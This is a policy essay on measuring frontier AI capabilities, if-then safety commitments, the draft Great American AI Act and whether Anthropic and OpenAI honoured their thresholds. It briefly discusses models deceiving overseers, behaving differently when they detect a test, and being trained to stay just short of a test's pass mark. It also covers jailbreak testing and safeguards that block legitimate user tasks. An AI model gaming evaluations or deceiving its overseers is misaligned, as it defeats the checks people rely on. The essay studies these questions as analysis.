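Some people doubt that governments should measure AI progress, or that they should do it with the companies' help. Dean Ball called a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary government testing a mistake, because it prepared the ground for a licensing regime. He is right that a government that can score models will find it easier to license them, and some people support scoring partly for that reason. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, worried instead about the companies' influence under an OpenAI policy blueprint, in which CAISI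 would develop its test methods with the firms it measures. This would quickly make up for the access, methods and talent the government lacks, but it would give the firms a say in how hard the tests are. With only about five frontier developers, she thought, a government-run assessment might be both faster and more independent.

### Writing a trend into law

A legislature can use a trend without relying heavily on any one number. The simplest method is periodic review: the law sets a date by which someone must examine the evidence, or the rules expire unless legislators renew them. But AI capabilities can change a lot between reviews. If time horizons double every 196 days, the slowest of METR's fits, they grow about 3.6-fold in a year and 48-fold in three. If they double every 131 days, they grow about 7-fold in a year and 330-fold in three. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States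 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, complaining about a three-year limit on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

Rules can be updated more quickly if the legislature sets their purpose and delegates the details to an agency. In the United States, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Khan argued that this procedure is worth its delays because it makes capture by the best-informed company harder and lets businesses plan. Legislators can also keep a veto. Biometric Update described a 2025 bill under which the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the AI systems it covers, but the change would need a joint resolution of Congress. Requiring that approval protects democratic control but gives up most of the speed.

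A law can tie payments or duties to a published statistic so that they adjust automatically. American Social Security payments, for example, rise with consumer prices each year without a vote. This works because the price index is old and published on schedule, and its methods change slowly. METR's series is the nearest thing AI has to such an index, but a duty tied to it would have moved with METR's choice of tasks as well as with the models, so automatic indexing is premature for AI. Review dates and delegated updating give someone a chance to notice when the measurement is wrong.

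### The Great American AI Act

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, tried to write much of this into one law. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company can look up both figures, so deciding whom the law covers would not depend on any measure of AI progress.

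Judging whether a covered company has done enough is harder. Under the draft, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with weapons, committing crimes unsupervised or escaping control. No existing test gives the probability of such an event for a particular model, so an auditor who took the definition literally would have to make the number up.

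The draft also provides for some of the missing measurement tools. CAISI would monitor "overall trends" in AI progress at home and among competitors, catalogue the metrics that industry and academics use, and test whether they work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would have $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and could revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods had become obsolete. A separate prize competition would reward good benchmarks of how far AI can automate jobs. But no duty in the summary starts or stops depending on what CAISI finds about the trend. The monitoring would inform Congress and the agency, but someone would still have to act on it.

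The draft's main weakness is the order of events. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years, including California's transparency law. Its own transparency and audit duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Khan had warned of a similar gap in OpenAI's blueprint, under which Congress could override working state laws before the federal tests existed. To show how long definitions take, she cited a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. At that pace, the Great American AI Act would expire before its measurements were ready.

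Bullock argued that capacity takes years to build, so the government should start building it before it is needed. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, largely because CAISI and the Commerce Department could issue detailed rules, which he thought no state agency could do as well. But he doubted that Commerce, under a secretary sceptical of AI safety concerns, would put much effort in. He also opposed passing the draft as written because it overrode too many state laws.

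*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors split their AI legislation into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The part that would build the capacity to measure AI progress did best. In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis, with an amendment requiring CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. But the bill authorises only $20 million a year, a fifth of the draft's figure. Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, although the committee's chairman said he favoured more money.

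The safety duties went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. By mid-September none of the split-off bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined vote in December. But the partnership came under strain. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would let stronger state laws survive, and ten days later she had still not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on. They also reported that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. In June, Khan had found no agreed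 way to measure recursive self-improvement.

At the start of December 2026, the Great American AI Act was not law and its successor was still a draft in revision. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then has to start again.

### What a usable indicator needs

The draft's section on jobs contains its best model for an official AI indicator. The Labor Department would name at least 15 occupations that AI is likely to affect and, every year, publish forecasts of employment in each occupation two, four and eight years ahead. Each forecast would be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. The department would also have to explain its methods and gaps in the data, periodically check its past accuracy, and keep a public archive of every forecast and score. A government could report on AI capabilities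 in much the same way.

Regulators would need several measures, at least one for each danger the rules address, each reported with a range. An official who had received GPT-5.6 Sol's result as "between 11 and more than 270 hours" would have known not to base a decision on it. When testers change their tasks, they should also score older models on the new set, as METR did, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in AI.

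Gaming the tests is harder to prevent. Keeping test problems secret helps prevent leaks, and replacing them regularly helps prevent saturation. The testers should decide how to count cheating before they see any results, because any choice made afterwards will favour somebody. They also need access to models that companies are using internally, and a way to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. None of this works if the developer controls which results the public sees, which was the limitation of METR's work inside Anthropic.

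Interim updates to the *International AI Safety Report* are useful, but a report that comes out early when a lot has happened will tend to make progress look fast. Company launches are biased in a different way, as GPT-5 showed. A report published on a fixed quarterly date would avoid both biases, and time horizons that double every 131 days would grow only about 1.6-fold between issues.

The law also has to settle what happens when the indicator gives no usable reading, as in June 2026. People who want less regulation can reasonably say that a company shouldn't have to pay for safeguards just because a test stopped working, while people who want more can reply that tests tend to stop working at the top of their range, when models are most capable. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind leaned towards the second view on biological weapons. Each released a model with extra safeguards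 because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, although it couldn't show that it was.

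## What does an if-then rule cost if the capability never arrives?

Extra safeguards on a model that may be harmless cost money, and anyone making the if-then reply has to account for that cost. The reply is attractive because someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept the rule and expect never to pay for the safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave a detailed early statement of if-then commitments, an idea he had helped METR develop in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

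### The five parts of a rule

Under Karnofsky's if-then commitments, a developer whose model has a named capability must delay release or development until matching safeguards are in place. His main example is a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction.

The threat model describes how the capability would lead to harm. Few people know how to make a biological weapon, and even fewer of them want to. An expert might be able to supply a novice with the missing knowledge by exchanging messages and photographs, and a model that could do the same would give anyone access to an expert adviser. The danger also depends on things outside AI. For example, tight enough controls on DNA synthesis could make a biological weapon infeasible even with good advice.

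The capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the point at which the model's advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The test shows whether a model is near that point. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group only the equipment, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody could run this experiment, because the participants would be making and releasing real weapons. Researchers could use a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory problems, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over Slack to find out where novices get stuck. Most testers just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is much cheaper. A model that answers badly would probably be a bad adviser.

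The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and may store its weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. Testers check the first requirement by trying to extract dangerous answers, and they approve the protections only if those attempts fail.

The last part of an if-then rule says that if safeguards aren't ready, the developer must not release or even store the model. This probably means pausing development once tests show that the threshold is close. Some companies leave this part out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey of twelve published safety policies, of which nine had capability thresholds but only eight had conditions for halting development.

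Karnofsky later proposed criteria for choosing thresholds in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). The threat has to be plausible and very large, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The capability should be one that might arrive fairly soon, described clearly enough to guide the design of a test. The safeguards should be difficult to put in place, since a developer can adopt easy ones immediately.

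### Why a sceptic could agree

Karnofsky described an if-then commitment as "an appealing compromise", since people who expect the capability soon would expect important safeguards to follow, while people who expect it late or never would expect the rule to amount to "little beyond running evaluations". Chris Painter, METR's policy director, argued in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that people who think the dangers are far away "shouldn't be upset", because if they are right the policy will require no interventions.

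If this is correct, developers would pay only for tests were progress to stall short of Karnofsky's threshold, so slow progress is no reason to reject the rule. A sceptic who objects that the safeguards would be ruinous seems to admit that the capability might arrive.

But a sceptic may instead worry that the rule will take effect without the capability. The compromise suits people who doubt that models will ever know enough biology to be good advisers. It is less suitable for those who expect models to know plenty of biology but think novices will still fail in the laboratory. If they are right, the novices will fail in Karnofsky's ideal experiment. But a model could still pass a written test of biology knowledge, and the developer could end up paying for safeguards anyway.

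### What developers pay before the trigger

Karnofsky expected sceptics to accept the cost of testing, which grows as models improve. A cheap set of questions can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only while the model does badly on it. After that, testers need harder tasks and eventually experiments with people, which take money and time. Painter said METR spent months building RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. Models soon did about as well as people do in their first two hours. He expected it to become harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

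Preparing the safeguards also costs money before a model reaches the threshold. Karnofsky's criteria make this unavoidable, because he reserves if-then rules for safeguards that are costly or take a lot of advance work. A developer can't wait until the trigger to start work that takes two years. He imagined a company forecasting when its models would cross the threshold and staffing its security and safety teams to be ready by then, and he quoted Anthropic as having "had to greatly ramp up hiring" for this purpose. This costs far more than "running evaluations", and a company that forecasts fast progress will spend the money even if the forecast is wrong.

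Painter counted the early spending as a benefit. Companies with such policies put people and attention into security, which he didn't think they would have done otherwise. But he also said someone in the industry had warned that a 30-person company might have to stop all other work to meet the security requirements. A large developer can spread the cost of a security team over billions of dollars of revenue, so a rule that didn't exempt small companies would burden them most.

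A statute adds legal work. Lawyers have to decide what a phrase like "substantial chance" requires, record why the company judged that a model did not meet that standard, and be ready to defend the judgment. Companies with voluntary policies do some of this work too. Several involve their boards in the decisions and say they intend to bring in outside auditors.

Neither Karnofsky nor Painter estimates these costs. Anthropic, which introduced its first set of stricter safeguards in May 2025, called the costs "reasonable" in its February 2026 announcement of a revised policy but gave no figure. Some of the money would be well spent even if the capability never arrived, because protection against theft of model weights also protects a company's most valuable trade secret. A sceptic can fairly answer that a company would buy that protection without a rule.

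### What false alarms cost

If sceptics are right and the capability never arrives, the largest burden of an if-then rule probably comes from false alarms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky recommended leaving a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest the threshold is near. The buffer protects against missing a dangerous model but makes more false alarms inevitable.

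Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in a hundred has the capability, and a test flags 95% of the models that have it and 30% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 95 dangerous ones and 2,970 harmless ones, so about 97% of the alarms would be false. If no model ever had the capability, the test would still flag 3,000 of them. So even if sceptics are right about the capability, the rule still imposes a burden, which depends on how often the test is wrong and not on how firmly anyone believes the danger is remote.

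Anthropic's experience suggests that false alarms are a practical problem. In February 2026 it wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), and nobody has shown whether the precaution was necessary.

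If AI progress is slow, the burden of an if-then rule depends on where progress stops. If models had levelled off in 2023, when they still did badly on simple tests, a developer could have repeated those tests for years with little effort. If they had levelled off in early 2026, Anthropic could not have confirmed or ruled out that its models were dangerous, and it would have had to keep the safeguards running until somebody finished a decisive study. Painter's claim that sceptics have nothing to be upset about is true only in the first case.

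People who want stricter rules have the opposite complaint about the same ambiguity. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic justified revising its policy partly on the grounds that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold reached if doing so would force it to pay for costly safeguards or even pause. Staying silent saves the developer money if the alarm would have been false, but it leaves the public exposed if the threshold has been reached.

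### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

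A risk threshold is closer to what people care about than a capability threshold. A model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk if only a few vetted researchers can use it, and a rule based on risk would take that into account. But somebody has to estimate the risk, and nobody has a record of AI-assisted attacks comparable to the long records engineers have of aircraft failures. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to build and release.

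An attempt at the calculation shows why they were cautious. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from each type of attack as

*expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success*

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They estimated that public access to a frontier model would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. That figure is proportional to their estimate of all existing cybercrime damage, $500 billion with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so that uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly $14 billion to $136 billion for the added harm. They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help, and they presented the figures as illustrations. For biological weapons, Karnofsky's example, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

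Companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, or broad risk levels without probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the first set of published frameworks, including these:

| Developer | What switches the duty on | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. "Critical": it could open new ones | Add safeguards at High; halt further development at Critical until safeguards meet the standard |
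| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk level | Withhold release at High; stop development at Critical |
| Amazon | A capability that could do significant public harm if misused | Withhold public release until mitigations are in place |
| xAI | Scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities | Apply heightened safeguards in high-risk scenarios |

Meta calls its limits "risk thresholds" because they start from outcomes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) records one of them, the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Unlike the numerical limits used in aviation, this threshold describes a harmful event without saying how likely it is allowed to be.

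Legislators have mostly used training compute, rather than capability or risk thresholds, to decide which models a law covers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that they have used it as a proxy, at 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order. A developer can forecast compute before training begins but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Setting a risk threshold would also require a government to state how many expected deaths it will tolerate, which few politicians would do willingly.

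California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by severity, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but set no numerical limit on its probability. Both laws require developers to publish their own frameworks for managing such risks, so capability thresholds enter the law mainly through documents the companies wrote.

### Promises, statutes and a treaty

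How much a sceptic should worry about false alarms depends on who can enforce the rule. A company can change a voluntary commitment that becomes burdensome, which protects it from a badly drawn threshold but makes the commitment less reliable for everyone else. Anthropic made such a revision in February 2026, when it separated what it would do alone from the safeguards it recommended for the whole industry. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opened with those recommendations. Karnofsky, one of the main advocates of the change, had written in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the revision as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had dropped a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

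If a statute sets the threshold, a mistake in it can last until the legislature corrects it. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments. He wanted companies to try them first, followed by industry standards and outside audits, and then regulation based on what had proved practical, perhaps within about two years. Anthropic's difficulty in applying its own thresholds suggests that this timetable was optimistic.

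Scholefield and colleagues go further and propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would need to include the United States and China. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine any model above it during development, with access to its inner workings. Participating states would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. Developers would also face audits of their security and management. Cloud companies would report their customers' compute use, and governments would track chips, look for data centres and carry out inspections.

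The pause is conditional, but the audits, reports and inspections would start the day the treaty took effect. A sceptic who expected no dangerous capability would still pay for them, and they are a much larger fixed cost than Karnofsky's "running evaluations". Supporters can reply that a pause is useless if rivals can ignore it in secret, so any international rule needs inspections.

The treaty would also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince the institutes that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over this. Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial with novices. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. For a model with ambiguous results, like Anthropic's, Righetti's approach would leave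 policymakers without a case for a pause, while a strict reading of the treaty would require a pause. A sceptic could reasonably accept one of these rules and reject the other, though both depend on a test result.

### Could a regulator call any threshold met?

Sceptics have good evidence for distrusting vague wording. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could "significantly help" fairly well-resourced groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's comment, in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, that on a face-value reading "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risk the policy was meant to address, judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. If a statute had contained the same sentence, a hostile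 regulator could have declared that much of the industry had met the threshold.

The vagueness could equally help a company that wanted to avoid its duties, since Anthropic interpreted its own words. Both sides therefore have a reason to want precise drafting.

Karnofsky suggested pairing each threshold with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. In the weapons example, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A drafter could then specify who counts as an amateur, what help the control group gets, how many people must succeed and who runs the trial. Under such a rule, a regulator couldn't declare the threshold crossed because of a good score on a biology exam.

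The baseline needs to be chosen just as carefully. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps the standard from slipping as people get used to more capable models. But a model could then count as a large improvement over 2021 while adding little to what anyone could already get from a rival's product.

Anterola and colleagues offer an even simpler rule for cyberattacks, under which stricter safeguards would apply to any model that completes a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network at least once within a set computing budget. An auditor could check this, unlike a standard such as "significantly help". But a simulated network is not a real company with staff defending it, as they acknowledge, so the rule may still take effect at the wrong level of danger. A developer could also train its model to stay just short of the pass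 mark.

Careful drafting can limit the burden of a false alarm, though it can't settle how much risk is worth tolerating or make a slow experiment finish before the next model comes out. A rule could impose safeguards when quick tests suggest danger and let them lapse after a fixed period unless the harder test confirms it. This would limit the burden if the sceptics are right, but people who fear the capability would object that the safeguards might lapse only because nobody had finished the experiment.

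## Were the triggers honoured when the capabilities arrived?

The if-then reply is meant to assure sceptics that the burden will be small if dangerous capabilities never appear, and everyone else that safeguards will be ready if they do. When Karnofsky set out the idea in 2024, nobody could test the second assurance, because no model had reached the thresholds that call for stricter safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have since decided several times that a model had reached one, or might have.

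| Date | Company | Threshold | What it had promised | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3: help for novices making chemical or biological weapons | Not to train or deploy such a model without adequate safeguards | Adopted the safeguards as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | High, biology | Strong security, and protection against misuse before release | Treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution and released it with added safeguards |
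| February 2026 | OpenAI | High, cyber | The same, plus protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but decided that the extra protection was not required |
| 2026 | Anthropic | CB-1, which covers much the same danger as the ASL-3 threshold | To keep the ASL-3 safeguards or improve them | Treated CB-1 as reached and kept them |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | CB-2: help for expert teams making new and far worse weapons | To extend the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses | Judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it |
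| August to September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical, cyber | To halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards | Paused part of the work, tightened its controls and cleared GPT-6 Astra for release |

The companies set all of these thresholds themselves and also decided when a model had reached them. They did roughly what they had promised at the lower thresholds, but it is harder to judge whether they did so at the higher ones.

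### Where the trigger worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force that May, committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 protected against both the misuse of a model to make weapons and the theft of its weights. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 while the evidence on biological weapons was still ambiguous.

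Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* what the commitment changed inside the company. To make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), Anthropic had to build classifiers, fit them into its products, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, decide whom to exempt, and get partners who sell access to the models to run the same filters. Many of the people involved had other priorities, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed it without something very like the policy, although he isn't sure the result was worth the effort. He was less happy with the policy's effect on security, where it drew attention to the theft of weights, perhaps at the expense of dull, general improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

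Anthropic also loosened the security standard in the month it adopted it. The old version excluded only insiders working for a state at a highly sophisticated level from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and called this a minor revision. Karnofsky thinks that stopping skilled employees with authorised access to the weights was never realistic in the time available. He may be right, but a commitment is not very firm if the company can weaken it just before having to meet it.

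OpenAI's handling of biology is the other fairly clean case. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, OpenAI published the steps it was taking on safeguards, testing and security. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer, as High. Karnofsky had imagined this sequence.

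### A dispute over what High required

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping one of the safeguards required at that level. OpenAI denied the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The missing safeguard concerned misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguard only for a model that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that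 OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The framework's wording gives some support to both readings. One column of a table lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for a High cyber model, including protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, with no condition attached. The phrase about autonomy is in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. I expect most readers to treat the safeguard as unconditional, as the Midas Project did, but OpenAI's reading isn't absurd. OpenAI itself called the wording "ambiguous" and clarified it in the safety report released with the model, just when the commitment began to apply.

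The framework called for misalignment safeguards at High in only one of its three categories, cyber. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from the time of the 2025 rewrite, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI gave no level of assurance for its safeguards. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports that criticism.

### What "halt" meant

OpenAI's promise for the Critical level was much stronger. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general instruction. For such a model, the *Preparedness Framework* committed OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

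On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened its security controls, added monitoring to all of Astra's agentic uses and paused only the internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 1 September, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and an operating system during expert-led tests and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated it the company's first Critical model and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

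Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. In OpenAI's favour, the duty to halt lasted only until it had specified the safeguards, and it started specifying them on the day it announced the possible danger. It also acted before it was sure, as a buffer is meant to make it do. However, "halt further development" doesn't naturally mean continuing whatever development passes a new set of controls. The framework had also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still planning that revision on 18 August, and two weeks later OpenAI cleared Astra for release under the old document. So the model already existed when OpenAI worked out what the Critical standard required and decided that the model met it.

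I'd call this trigger partly honoured, because it caused real delay and expense. It also produced some of the few published figures on the burden of a triggered duty. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute used by its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models, and said that the security work had brought "great cost and delays" to research. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), an interrupted task would stop if a customer was running it through OpenAI's programming interface.

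The protection was still incomplete. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of screening had to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

### Two weeks in May and June

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 raises a similar difficulty. The threshold used the "significantly help" wording, which Anthropic had itself criticised, until 26 May 2026, when Anthropic revised it "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, in the system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

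Both decisions may have been correct. A threshold that half the industry has already crossed is useless as a trigger. But when the same company writes a definition and applies it within two weeks, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the definition is better or just convenient.

The answer mattered less than one might expect. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic planned to respond to a model at this threshold by extending protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use and advising policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It recommended much stronger security for the whole industry, roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale drawn up by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, but did not promise to reach that level on its own.

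### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Until version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the central pledge in Anthropic's policy was to temporarily pause training more powerful models if its progress outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Under the new version, Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now this means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with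 such a model can make that argument about its own model. It must then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation looks much like the industry of 2026. The leading companies were too close together for the first promise to apply, and the second no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic can still pause if it wants to, as it made explicit in version 3.1, but it is no longer committed to pausing in ordinary competitive conditions.

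Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments, and with reports on its models' risks every three to six months, some of which must go to outside reviewers. According to GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that Anthropic issued a 186-page report in August 2026 and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. The public can read and criticise that judgment, which has some value, but the old policy would have set the standard in advance.

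### Was it right to drop it?

Karnofsky took significant responsibility for the change and defended it without regret. His main argument is that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, and can otherwise get in the way of doing the right thing. Staff can end up spending time on compliance instead of more useful safety work, or following the letter of a rule they think is silly, and people inside and outside the company can come to resent safety policies in general.

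Karnofsky's example was the next level up, ASL-4, which most people understood to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it amounted to a pause. He didn't think a lone pause would do any good, because competitors would carry on and, with the evidence so ambiguous, governments would probably think Anthropic was raising a false alarm.

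He also denied that a pause had ever been the goal. When he and METR developed the idea in 2023, they wanted to push companies to build safeguards sooner, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. METR's first post on the idea suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals were racing ahead, provided that it openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

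One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that Anthropic's old pledge read as unconditional, and that the company could have written down that it depended on what others did if it had always meant that. The old policy did allow revisions if other developers did not make similar commitments, but Karnofsky agrees that it easily gave the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". According to thezvi, some observers concluded that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, nobody else has much reason to.

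The more damaging criticism is that Anthropic loosened the promise as the condition for it came near. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had written that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, a threshold for automating AI research. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic said it was restructuring "before we reach these higher levels". Karnofsky says that the motive was to fix design flaws and that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. I believe him, but this doesn't do much to answer the criticism, because the flaw he describes, that the safeguards could not be ready in time, only becomes urgent when the threshold is close.

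Anthropic's conduct at the AI R&D-4 threshold was better than this suggests. The old policy would have required it to publish an argument that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment once a model crossed that threshold. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A company can carry out a duty while still arguing about whether it has been triggered, at least when the duty is to publish a document, but this is much harder when the duty is to stop.

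Karnofsky may well be right about what Anthropic should do, but his argument weakens the if-then reply. An if-then commitment appeals to worried people only because its burdensome requirements will take effect when the capability arrives. If a company can reasonably drop those requirements when they are about to apply, the worried people have accepted a delay and received nothing firm in return.

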